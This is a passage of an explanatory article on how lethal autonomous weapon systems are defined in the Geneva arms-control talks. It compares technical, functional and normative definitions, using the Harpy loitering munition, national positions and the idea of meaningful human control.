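# Defining lethal autonomous weapons: technical performance or missing human judgement

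## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and why does the definition matter?

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can find and attack targets without human intervention once a person has activated it. Diplomats in Geneva have been trying to agree on an exact definition since 2014. Some governments prefer to define these weapons by how far the machine learns or how freely it operates. Others prefer to define them by the absence of a person exercising judgement over the use of force in an attack. On 4 September 2026 states adopted by consensus a text that describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operator. The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines that wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!,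 2026).

### One attack

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, and it attacks radars. The manufacturer's brochure, IAI's *HARPY Anti-Radiation Loitering Munition* (2025), describes it as "fully autonomous" and says it has more than 40 years of operational experience.

Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System* describes how the drone finds and attacks radars. Navigational waypoints set before launch define the patrol area. A rocket launches the drone, which flies to the area by itself and can stay there for several hours while its seeker searches for radar transmissions. When the seeker picks up a suspicious signal, the software compares it with a library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat. If the signal matches, the drone dives almost vertically, homes in on the transmission and detonates just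 above the antenna. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the drone can break off and resume circling. The crew need not know in advance that there is a radar in the area, a feature that IAI advertises.

People decided to attack and chose the area and the hour. Other people had earlier decided which signals the library would list as hostile. That list is the weapon's target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that a system treats as marking a target. But no person chose which particular radar to attack or the exact minute, because the weapon selected its target by matching a signal to an entry in the library.

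("Picked" is a loose word for what software does, and some governments object to it. Israel argued in 2018 that such weapons should not be regarded as "deciding" anything, since humans always decide and the weapons "are decided upon". Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, list the statement among twelve official definitions.)

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of armed conflict, accepts that a human always makes the decision to launch. But it writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that users of these weapons "do not choose, and likely will not know" which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where. The person who fires an ordinary guided missile has a particular target in mind, while the Harpy's crew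 has only a description of a target and an area.

The tasks that matter most in this attack are identifying a target, selecting it for attack, and engaging it, which means applying force to it. Diplomats and lawyers call these the critical functions. Hardly anyone in Geneva worries about a drone taking off, navigating or avoiding obstacles by itself. The ICRC's definition leaves out weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined. It also leaves out decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people but apply no force themselves. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that the working description in Geneva leaves them out too, although some critics think they raise much the same problems as autonomous weapons.

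The ICRC counts landmines, some loitering munitions, and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles as autonomous weapons, because in each of them a sensor reading triggers the force without human intervention. None of this requires artificial intelligence. Autonomy can also be a setting. IAI sells a smaller relative of the Harpy that works either fully autonomously or with a person in the loop, so the same airframe may perform the critical functions alone on one mission and wait for approval on the next.

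### Three kinds of definition

A *technical definition* depends on properties of the machine, such as learning, adaptation or degree of autonomy. China's 2018 proposal, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, lists five: the weapon is lethal; no human intervenes during the entire task; nobody can terminate it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and it evolves by learning from its environment, beyond what humans expect. The Harpy almost certainly does not meet this definition. It compares signals with a stored library, and nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it learns. It also does not attack regardless of target.

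A *functional definition* classifies a weapon by the tasks it performs without a person, whatever its technology. The ICRC, for example, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. That definition covers both the Harpy and a landmine with no computer in it. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 also uses a functional definition.

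Under a *normative definition*, a weapon counts as autonomous if it lacks the human judgement or control that ought to be present. The UN Secretary-General used such a test in 2023 when calling for a ban on systems that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) takes that proposal as one starting point. Whether the Harpy qualifies depends on facts that are not in its brochure: what the commander had learned about the patrol area, how many hours the drone was to circle, who had checked the library, and perhaps whether anyone could call it back. Two identical Harpys could therefore be classified differently.

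An engineer with the design documents can apply the first two kinds of definition. The third is harder to apply because it requires facts about a particular use and a standard for how much human involvement is enough. But it directly addresses what people object to, which is rarely the presence of a learning algorithm in itself.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs every weapon, whatever its technology. Three of its duties come up often in this debate.

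*Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Combatants who have surrendered, or who are out of action because of wounds or sickness, may not be attacked either. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

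*Proportionality* prohibits an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker must make this comparison before the attack, using the information reasonably available.

Taking *precautions* means doing what is feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

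For the Harpy, distinction is easier than proportionality. A military radar is what lawyers call a military objective by nature, so its status does not change from day to day, and few civilian objects transmit the same signal. Proportionality is harder because the expected harm depends on who is near the antenna, which a seeker that measures radio emissions cannot detect. Somebody has to have considered that harm for the whole patrol area and the full length of the patrol.

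Changing only a weapon's target profile can greatly change the legal risk. The ICRC gives the example of a system that attacks the converted utility trucks an enemy uses to move soldiers. Civilians may be fleeing in trucks of the same shape. A truck is also a lawful target only while it is in military use, and one that carried troops in the morning may carry a family in the afternoon. Targeting people is harder still, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and a soldier about to shoulder one can look alike to a sensor. The machine performs the same critical functions in all these cases, so a functional definition cannot show by itself which weapons are unlawful.

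The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, places the obligations of IHL on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If only people can owe the duty to distinguish, and no person intervenes after activation, then a person has to make the legal assessment before activation. The ICRC likewise concludes that the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might carry out, over the entire area and period of its operation, including reasonably foreseeable changes. It adds that this is feasible only under tight limits on targets, area and time.

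In that reasoning, the ICRC treats the attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon, but it acknowledges that views differ on this point. Another view is that the attack begins only when the weapon selects a target, when there may be no human decision for the law to govern. The ICRC's reading has a precedent in the rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment someone lays the mine.

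### Scope and prohibition

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols deal with particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) first met in November 2017, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that, since a 2023 decision, the group's task has been to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument while leaving open what kind of instrument it would be. The Dutch chair has pursued this since 2024 through successive drafts known as the rolling text. Under consensus, a handful of states can block what the majority wants, whereas the UN General Assembly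 can decide by a two-thirds vote. SIPRI reports that critics have long objected to the consensus rule for this reason, and that others reply that limits on these weapons would achieve little without the large military powers. The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 countries agreed to the September 2026 text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text was ready in time for the treaty's Review Conference, due that November.

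Under a consensus rule, every state has to accept every word of a text, and whether a state can accept a definition depends on what the definition is for. A definition can set the *scope* of some rules, as when a traffic law defines "vehicle" to establish what speed limits and licences apply to, without banning vehicles. Or it can mark what is *forbidden*. For example, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers prohibits the use of laser weapons whose specific design purpose includes causing permanent blindness.

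The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft separates definition from regulation. Its first part describes a LAWS in functional terms. Another part prohibits some LAWS, including any that are inherently indiscriminate, and prohibits using a LAWS whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. For the rest, it calls for human judgement and control. Many delegations favour this two-tier approach, in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, though Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that the GGE has never formally adopted it. The ICRC also favours this approach. It defines autonomous weapons broadly enough to include ship defences that navies have used for years, and in August 2026 it stressed that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). It wants to ban unpredictable systems and those that target people, and to restrict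 all others.

If one definition has to do both jobs, a government that expects a ban on whatever the definition covers has a strong reason to keep it narrow, and technical traits are a convenient way to do so. The clearest example is China's fourth trait, that the weapon kills regardless of target, because IHL already prohibits such weapons as indiscriminate. Taddeo and Blanchard similarly object to definitions that require abilities no existing system has. A state can renounce such weapons without giving anything up, while the systems it is developing stay outside the discussion.

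Using a normative test to set the treaty's scope creates a different problem. If a LAWS is by definition a weapon without adequate human control, then a weapon with adequate control is not a LAWS, and the rules on testing, training and deactivation meant to keep it under control do not apply to it. A ministry could exempt its system from the treaty by asserting that its officers exercise judgement. The same test is much less of a problem in a prohibition. According to Digital Watch, the November 2024 rolling text used it this way, prohibiting the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The functional description had already brought the weapon within the treaty's scope, so the test only determined whether its use was acceptable.

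The scope of the category matters even if no one ever bans the weapons in it, because those weapons still attract legal reviews, tests and training requirements. A state may also reasonably suspect that a description agreed now will later become a prohibition. The experts saw this problem early, and their 2017 report encouraged a working definition "without prejudice" to what states might later regulate. The group now uses the term "characterisation", which commits its members to less than "definition" would, and the December 2025 draft left room to modify it or to exclude certain types of system.

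The bargain seems to have partly worked. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written shortly before the final session, endorsed the characterisation as the foundation for every later provision but strongly objected that the draft did not ban weapons that target people. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the characterisation is descriptive and that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

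## Why have definitions based on technical performance been disputed?

The wording that states adopted in September 2026 covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target by themselves. Britain and China had each published a much narrower definition. Britain's covered only machines that understood what their commander was trying to achieve. China's covered only weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped by anyone and kept learning in the field. Critics objected that these definitions left out the autonomous weapons that armed forces were buying and building.

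### The British definition

In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), the UK Ministry of Defence distinguished automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system responds to sensor readings by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action to bring about a desired state. It does not depend on human oversight, although people may still oversee it.

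If a commander ordered such a system to keep an enemy column from crossing a river, it would have to work out for itself whether to attack the vehicles, destroy the bridge, or hold fire because the column had already turned back. The ministry wrote that autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need human-level situational understanding. It concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development qualified as autonomous. It classed a system that followed rules without human-level understanding as only automated, however complex the rules were.

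This had an odd result. The ministry considered an unmanned aircraft that would fire a weapon on the basis of its own sensors, without asking a human. It called this "only a small technical step" beyond an aircraft that finds targets and reports them to a supervisor. Most people would call such an aircraft an autonomous weapon, but the ministry discussed it under the heading "Increasing Automation". (It also wrote that it had no intention of developing systems without human intervention in the weapon command chain.)

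The ministry kept the definition in a later doctrine publication, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), and added that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It thought such weapons were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all". In 2018 a House of Lords committee found that Britain's definition was out of step with those of its international partners, which were based on whether a human intervened rather than on what the machine understood.

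The government has since withdrawn the doctrine, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017), and its web page refers readers to a general publication on air power. In December 2023 another Lords committee urged ministers to adopt a functional definition, under which a weapon is fully autonomous if, once activated, it can perform all three critical functions with lethal force and without further input from an operator. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the UK Government declined to adopt any official definition because it feared that others would use one as the starting point for a ban.

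But the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, also from 2024, does define "fully autonomous" weapons, as those that operate without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility and accountability. This is in effect a normative definition. Britain still pledges not to develop fully autonomous weapons, in nearly the same words as in 2017, but "fully autonomous" used to refer to a very intelligent machine and now refers to a lack of human involvement.

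### China's five traits

In 2018 China used its five traits to describe LAWS in general. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) keeps the list almost word for word but uses it to identify the "unacceptable" autonomous weapons that states should prohibit. The traits are lethality, autonomy throughout the task, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing, and evolution, which means learning beyond human expectations.

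"Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they comply with IHL, and people always control them and can suspend them at any time. Each state would decide for itself how to regulate them.

China introduced the list with the words "include but not limited to", which suggests the list is open-ended. But in the next paragraph it proposed a ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", and *CCW Report*, a newsletter on the talks from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, also described the five as a package. If a weapon must have every trait to be banned, each trait added to the list makes the ban narrower.

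A weapon could also fit neither category. One that attacks only warships but that nobody can recall after launch is not "unacceptable", because it does not kill indiscriminately, but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. Canada raised a different problem, that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal autonomous weapons.

China has not publicly replaced the list. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako found the threshold unchanged through the 2025 sessions and saw no shift by early 2026. China's *Working paper* (November 2025) neither repeats the traits nor withdraws them. A month earlier, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had called for consensus on working characterisations before any treaty negotiations.

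Mako considers the definition remarkably narrow and argues that it excludes many systems that China itself is developing. Chinese delegates disagree. Researchers quoted in a forum post, *China's position on autonomous weapons*, interviewed some of the delegates and reported that they expected rapid advances, especially in the United States, to produce weapons with no human oversight soon. That may well be right, but lack of oversight is only the second trait, and such a weapon would not have to be indiscriminate or impossible to stop.

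### Twelve official definitions compared

Taddeo and Blanchard compared the wording of definitions from ten states, the ICRC and NATO, dating from 2012 to 2020. Some came from positions that governments had endorsed and others from official documents. The four most common features were autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control, and the purpose for which people use the weapon.

The twelve texts do not have equal standing. Canada had no official definition, so the one listed comes from its defence department, while Norway said that it had not settled on a legal definition. Some governments had more than one. Britain adopted NATO's definition of an autonomous system while keeping its own. In 2011 the Chinese army used a definition that covered any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically, which was much broader than the one China later took to Geneva.

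Even so, the comparison shows that governments agreed on little. France described LAWS in 2016 as future systems with no link of any kind to the military chain of command. Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time. The Dutch definition covered only weapons whose attack no human can stop after launch, which would exclude a ship's gun that its crew can switch off. The US directive, by contrast, expressly included weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

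Only France and China mentioned learning in their definitions. Taddeo and Blanchard consider its absence from the others a serious omission, because a weapon that adapts is harder to predict and responsibility for what it does is harder to assign. They also object to treating autonomy and human control as opposites, because a machine may be able to operate without help while a person still controls where, when and for what task it operates.

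They then propose a definition of their own, which they call value-neutral because it is meant to identify autonomous weapons without implying whether anyone should use them. In their definition, an autonomous weapon system is an artificial agent that

- can at least change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention;
- may also be able to change the rules by which it moves from one state to another;
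- has the purpose of exerting physical force against an object or a person; and
- can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention.

An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment. For example, a seeker that goes from searching to tracking has changed its state. If it also revises the criteria for making that switch, it has changed its transition rules, which is what Taddeo and Blanchard mean by adapting. They do not include human control among the conditions because they treat it as a way of operating the weapon. A *lethal* autonomous weapon is one whose goal is to exert force against people.

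The "or" in the last condition makes the definition very broad. Read literally, it could include an armed drone that identifies targets by itself but leaves its crew to select and attack them. The definition is also less neutral than its name suggests, because a definition without moral vocabulary can still determine who has to follow the rules. For example, Taddeo and Blanchard exclude landmines, which they consider merely automatic, while the ICRC includes them.

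### Four weapons and three tests

The table below applies the British wording, China's five traits and a plain functional test to four weapons. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. The mine is a simple one with a pressure fuse. The Harpy is the radar-hunting munition from the previous section, and the Reaper is an armed drone that a crew flies from a ground station. The functional test follows the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, which describes systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The ministry called Phalanx automated, but the other British results and all the Chinese ones come from applying the published wording to each weapon.

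| Weapon | British wording (2011, 2017) | China's five traits (2022) | Selects and engages without intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, in automatic mode | No. It follows preset rules. | No. The crew can switch it off, it fires only at what looks like an incoming threat, and it does not learn. | Yes. It detects the threat and fires without waiting for approval. |
| Anti-vehicle mine | No. It reacts to weight and understands nothing. | No, but only because it cannot learn. It is lethal, works alone, has no remote off switch and arguably kills regardless of target. | Disputed. The ICRC includes mines because a sensor reading triggers the force. Others doubt that a pressure plate "selects" anything. |
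| Harpy | No. It compares signals with a library and cannot interpret a commander's purpose. | No. It attacks only listed emitters, and nothing published suggests that it learns. | Yes. It matches a signal to its library and dives on the radar. |
| Reaper | No. A pilot flies it. | No. People control it throughout the mission. | No. The crew selects the target and releases the weapon. |

Neither technical definition covers any of the four systems, so both put the Harpy, which selects its own target, in the same category as the Reaper, whose crew selects every target. The functional test puts the two in different categories.

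The mine comes closest to meeting China's definition and is excluded only because it is too simple to learn. That does not make it any less dangerous to a family whose car drives over it.

### High bars and low bars

*The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by the campaign group Article 36, argues that the British definition of LAWS undermined Britain's pledge not to develop them. The group would have welcomed the pledge if the definition had not been so far-fetched. Tom Watts made a similar criticism to the Lords committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, describing the technical bar as very high and "possibly unattainable".

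Defining a class of weapons that does not yet exist is sometimes reasonable, because states can ban a weapon before anyone deploys it. China cites the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. But an advance ban achieves something only if somebody might otherwise want the weapon, and it is hard to see why an army would want one that it could not stop and that killed regardless of target. The UK Ministry of Defence itself thought that commanders and politicians were highly unlikely to want fully autonomous systems, because these could limit their own decision-making. The absence of any weapon that fits the definition is therefore a strong objection to using China's five traits as the boundary of a ban. It is strongest as an objection to the British wording where ministers used the pledge to reassure people who were worried about quite different weapons.

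A low bar has the opposite problem, because it covers weapons that few people want to ban. The functional test, for example, includes Phalanx, which entered service in the 1980s. The UK Government's worry about a ban is reasonable if the ban would apply to everything within the definition. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, avoids this problem much as the ICRC does, by asking for a broad scope with prohibitions and positive obligations within it.

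In 2016 the ICRC gave a further reason to include old weapons, which is that people can then examine what makes some of them acceptable. The British ministry, for example, defended Phalanx's automatic mode on the grounds that a human could not respond in time, that it fires only at incoming weapons in self-defence, and that it operates within very limited parameters. A regulator might want to require limits like these of newer systems, but there would be less reason to study them if the definition excluded Phalanx.

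Norway's definition excludes automatic weapons that have tight limits, and so avoids the awkward result of covering ship defences. But someone then has to decide how tight those limits must be, which is not a purely technical question.

### Automatic or autonomous?

The British definition depended on a clear line between automatic and autonomous systems, as does Taddeo and Blanchard's exclusion of landmines, but the line falls in a different place in each. The British ministry considers a machine that follows rules automated, while Taddeo and Blanchard think a rule-based system can be autonomous, as long as it can change its internal states without another agent's direct intervention. The Harpy is automated by the British standard and probably autonomous by theirs. Its manufacturer calls it fully autonomous, but the ministry warned that companies often use the word for systems it would consider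 automated.

There was disagreement within the British government too. A 2018 Ministry of Defence concept note, quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, says that no clear and universally agreed boundary exists. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports another definition from Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, which ties autonomy to a system that uses AI to determine its own course of action. The ministry's 2011 doctrine note was also inconsistent. It said that no existing unmanned aircraft was autonomous, but also that "a degree of autonomous operation" was probably already achievable against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings, citing data from two missiles, Brimstone and ALARM. ALARM, like the Harpy, homed in on radars.

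Taddeo and Blanchard reply that computer science has a clear distinction between automatic and autonomous agents, even if diplomats do not. An automatic agent reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal, as when a mine explodes under a wheel. An autonomous agent's behaviour depends on internal states that it can change by itself.

That works for a pressure mine. But a mine could also have a microphone and a processor that compares engine noises with a stored library of tank sounds, and detonate when it finds a match. It would do much the same as the Harpy, except fly. If the Harpy is autonomous, it is difficult to call this mine automatic, and if a fuse is improved step by step, there is no obvious point at which the mine changes from automatic to autonomous.

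The British ministry drew the line mainly on the ground that people who know a system's rules can predict its output. This is true of a thermostat, but less so of a weapon following a thousand rules in a crowded city, because it is hard to know which inputs the weapon will receive. The ministry recognised elsewhere in the 2017 doctrine that predictability probably falls as the mission and the environment become more complex. An "automated" weapon may therefore be predictable in one place and unpredictable in another, although its software is the same.

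### Changes in technology

China's fifth trait concerns learning in the field, which many systems that use machine learning do not do. For example, engineers may train a neural network to recognise vehicles, test it, and then freeze it before it is installed in a drone. The drone may make strange mistakes when it encounters a vehicle that was missing from the training images, but it lacks the fifth trait because it does not evolve. A weapon's behaviour can therefore be hard to foresee even if all its learning took place beforehand.

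A manufacturer can easily avoid the third trait, the lack of any way to terminate the operation, by adding an abort command. The command may be useless if the enemy jams the radio link or the dive lasts three seconds. But because China's definition requires all five traits, this one feature is enough to take a weapon outside the ban.

Critics of the British definition used to complain that nothing could meet it, but it is now unclear whether some systems already do. In 2011 the ministry reported that most estimates put artificial intelligence, as opposed to "complex and clever automated systems", between five and fifteen years away. Taddeo and Blanchard wrote in 2022 that AI was very unlikely to gain the capacities that the definition required. Software agents now take a goal in ordinary language, work out the steps and choose among alternatives, but the doctrine contains no test for whether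 this counts as understanding higher-level intent.

In its 2018 report, the GGE warned that setting a threshold of autonomy by technical criteria alone could be difficult, because autonomy is a spectrum, the understanding of it changes with technology, and one weapon's functions can differ in how autonomous they are.

### What technical criteria do well

Some experts at the first Geneva meeting in 2014 wanted autonomy to be measurable and based on objective criteria. Technical criteria are easier to verify, because an inspector can examine a machine but has much less evidence of an officer's judgement during an attack. They also give legal certainty, since a company designing a seeker can find out whether a rule will apply to its product without guessing how customers will use it. In its 2022 paper, China argued that clearer distinctions, such as those between remote-controlled, automatic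 and autonomous weapons, or between weapons against equipment and weapons against people, would make the discussion more scientific and progress easier.

Some technical criteria are easier to test than others. An engineer can check whether a weapon has an abort command, how it performs under jamming, and whether its software updates itself after deployment. But nobody can measure whether a weapon has exceeded "human expectations" without first deciding whose expectations matter, and China itself called for more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution. "Understanding" is at least as difficult to measure, so both of the definitions that governments defended as precise rely on terms that an inspector could not apply.

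Technical properties are more useful for deciding which extra duties apply to a weapon already covered by the rules. Learning is the best example. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a treaty on the law of armed conflict, requires states to check the legality of new weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard quote a 2017 report from the UN's disarmament research institute, which notes that a system that continues to learn is no longer the system that was verified for deployment. The Lords committee accordingly asked the government to set thresholds at which such changes would trigger a new review. A seeker with a fixed library and one that rewrote its library could both be LAWS, but only the second would need a new review for this reason.

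### Objections that also apply to functional definitions

Functional definitions avoid describing a class with no weapons in it, and they cope better with new technology because they name tasks and leave the means open. They are still open to the other objections. They are the definitions that set the low bar, and the dispute about mines shows that the problem of separating automatic from autonomous weapons can recur as a disagreement over what "select" means. In a related point about the US definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard discuss, the political scientist Heather Roff said it was unclear whether selecting a target included detecting it. If a person detects five vehicles and the software chooses one to attack, a government could argue about whether the person or the software selected the target.

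Taddeo and Blanchard also criticise the US and ICRC definitions for not mentioning adaptation. A functional test puts the seeker with a fixed library in the same category as the seeker that rewrites its library. This matters less if the rules for weapons that meet the definition treat the two differently, but the definition gives no reason to distinguish between them.

The UK Government raised a harder objection in 2024, which was that a functional definition describes what a system could do at one stage of its life, whatever controls people apply at other stages. A navy might disable a gun's automatic mode and never use that mode, but the gun could still meet the definition because of its potential to operate automatically. The objection applies directly to the September 2026 wording. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on the record that the words "is capable of"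 apply to the whole characterisation, and that a system's design purpose and primary function do not matter.

Judging by capability makes a definition harder to evade. If only current settings counted, a crew might be able to switch an automatic mode back on in seconds. Whether the British objection succeeds again depends on what rules apply to the systems covered. It is a convincing argument against banning every capable system, since the gun with its automatic mode disabled poses none of the danger that a ban would address, but it is much weaker against a duty to review the gun and train its crew. The government itself prefers to look at the control people exercise across a system's whole life, which cannot be determined by examining the machine.

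## What is the case for defining these weapons by the human judgement they leave out?

In 2024 Britain defined "fully autonomous" weapons by their lack of human involvement, a kind of definition that campaigners had developed partly in response to British policy. In 2013 a defence minister promised that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The campaign group Article 36 welcomed the promise in its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) but thought it too easy to keep. Somebody always sets some limits on even a fully autonomous weapon's mission, so almost any weapon is under human control in some sense. The group asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

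### The origin of "meaningful human control"

*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36's 2013 paper listed three requirements for it. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects, and why any particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

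The political scientist Heather Roff, who later worked with the group, makes a similar complaint about the common demand for a human "in the loop". Interviewed for *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016), Roff mentioned what the British defence ministry calls the Empty Hangar Problem: nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that an aircraft has gone to war on its own. People will always make the decision to use these weapons, so Roff thinks talk of a loop distracts from what is wrong with them.

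In April 2016 Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), set out the idea more fully for delegates in Geneva. (Richard Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36.) They started from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control at all. But a person who presses "fire" because a computer says so, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantial sense either. Something more is necessary, and Roff and Moyes proposed four elements of it:

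- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Predictability here depends partly on where and for how long people use the weapon. In a companion paper, Article 36 (2016) argued that in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer period of independent operation always means less control. A commander who launches a Harpy, the radar-hunting drone from the first section, may know at launch who is near the enemy's radars, but that knowledge may be out of date several hours later, even though the seeker works exactly as designed.

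Roff and Moyes's element of timely intervention is looser than the phrase "human control" suggests. They allow another system or process, as well as a person, to intervene, and they say that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days.

They are stricter about where human judgement has to apply. A person has to make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level. Approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it. The weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a human order, though one attack can include several targets.

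This strictness comes from a worry about the word "attack", which has no fixed boundaries in area or time. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon that strikes a group of fighting vehicles one by one. This might reasonably be one attack if the vehicles are close together in an area the commander knows. But the more widely they are scattered, the less the commander knows about each vehicle's surroundings. A state could still call it one attack, and one legal judgement would then have to cover all of it. Roff and Moyes want the control requirement to prevent this, so they think it is not enough to require that autonomous weapons comply with existing law.

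### From a definition to a requirement

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), argue that this approach replaces a "recalcitrant definitional problem" with a more tractable normative one. The task becomes deciding what kinds and levels of control people ought to have over weapons, rather than finding the boundary between automation and autonomy.

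Amoroso and Tamburrini reach this view by criticising the available definitions. Like other critics, they consider the old British one too narrow. They consider the American functional one too broad, because it groups Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets, with the Harpy and any future offensive weapon. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has sought a middle way by requiring a weapon to be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, what it will attack and why remains somewhat uncertain. Amoroso and Tamburrini find this appealing but point out that there are many kinds of complexity and that Sparrow gives no way to measure it. They conclude that the functional test is necessary but not sufficient to identify the weapons that raise moral concerns, and that negotiators should work on what human control to require. In their view, that control should vary with the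 mission, the place and the weapon.

The Brimstone missile illustrates the advantage of defining these weapons by the human judgement they leave out. An early version searched for targets by itself within an area that an operator had designated. Its users considered this incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. Nobody had to settle whether Brimstone was automatic or autonomous to decide that, in that campaign, a person had to choose the target.

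It is less clear that the normative problem is easier to negotiate. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that the consensus ends when states have to specify what human control consists of. States also agreed on a functional description in September 2026, so the definitional problem proved solvable once the description no longer had to single out the objectionable weapons. The more convincing part of the claim is that solving this problem settles little, because a description of what a weapon does leaves open what people are allowed to do with it.

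### Arguments from law, responsibility and dignity

In an earlier paper, *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (2017), Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish the duties of attackers from the rights of people under attack. The arguments from law and responsibility concern duties, while the argument from dignity concerns rights.

The argument from law goes roughly like this:

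1. International humanitarian law imposes its duties on people. Machines cannot owe them.
2. Some of these duties, such as weighing civilian harm against military advantage, require someone to evaluate each attack in the circumstances at the time.
3. A weapon that proceeds from one attack to another by itself carries out attacks that nobody has evaluated.
4. Therefore a person must exercise judgement over each attack, however capable the weapon is.

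Article 36 illustrates the first premise with a weapon that fires at the heat pattern of an armoured vehicle. The weapon runs a process rather than applying the rule of distinction, and a commander has to anticipate the results when judging whether the attack is lawful. For the second premise, the group cites the treaty rule on precautions, which applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The third premise is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how much a state can include in one attack.

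Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, reach a similar conclusion from administrative law, the law that governs how officials use their powers. They regard modern warfare as states exercising executive power against individuals. People who exercise such power must use proper discretion, which roughly means considering the case in front of them. A weapon cannot exercise discretion, so they conclude that autonomous weapons are unlawful.

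One difficulty is that soldiers act under orders, which exist largely so that soldiers do not have to weigh the case again. The duty of discretion may therefore belong mainly to the commander. If so, the argument still requires human judgement, but it does not show that anyone has to exercise it when the weapon fires.

One reason to want judgement on the spot is that the law has no definition of a civilian that an engineer could turn into a recognition algorithm. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman (2016) makes this point in *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing for the Geneva talks. Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. The drafters could leave it at that because they expected the people applying the rule to interpret it in each situation. Suchman also claimed that artificial intelligence had made no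 progress towards this ability in unpredictable environments. That claim is less convincing today than the legal point, because software can now follow loosely worded instructions in situations that its designers did not specify, although this is a long way from showing that a weapon can recognise a surrender.

The argument from responsibility concerns what happens after an unlawful attack:

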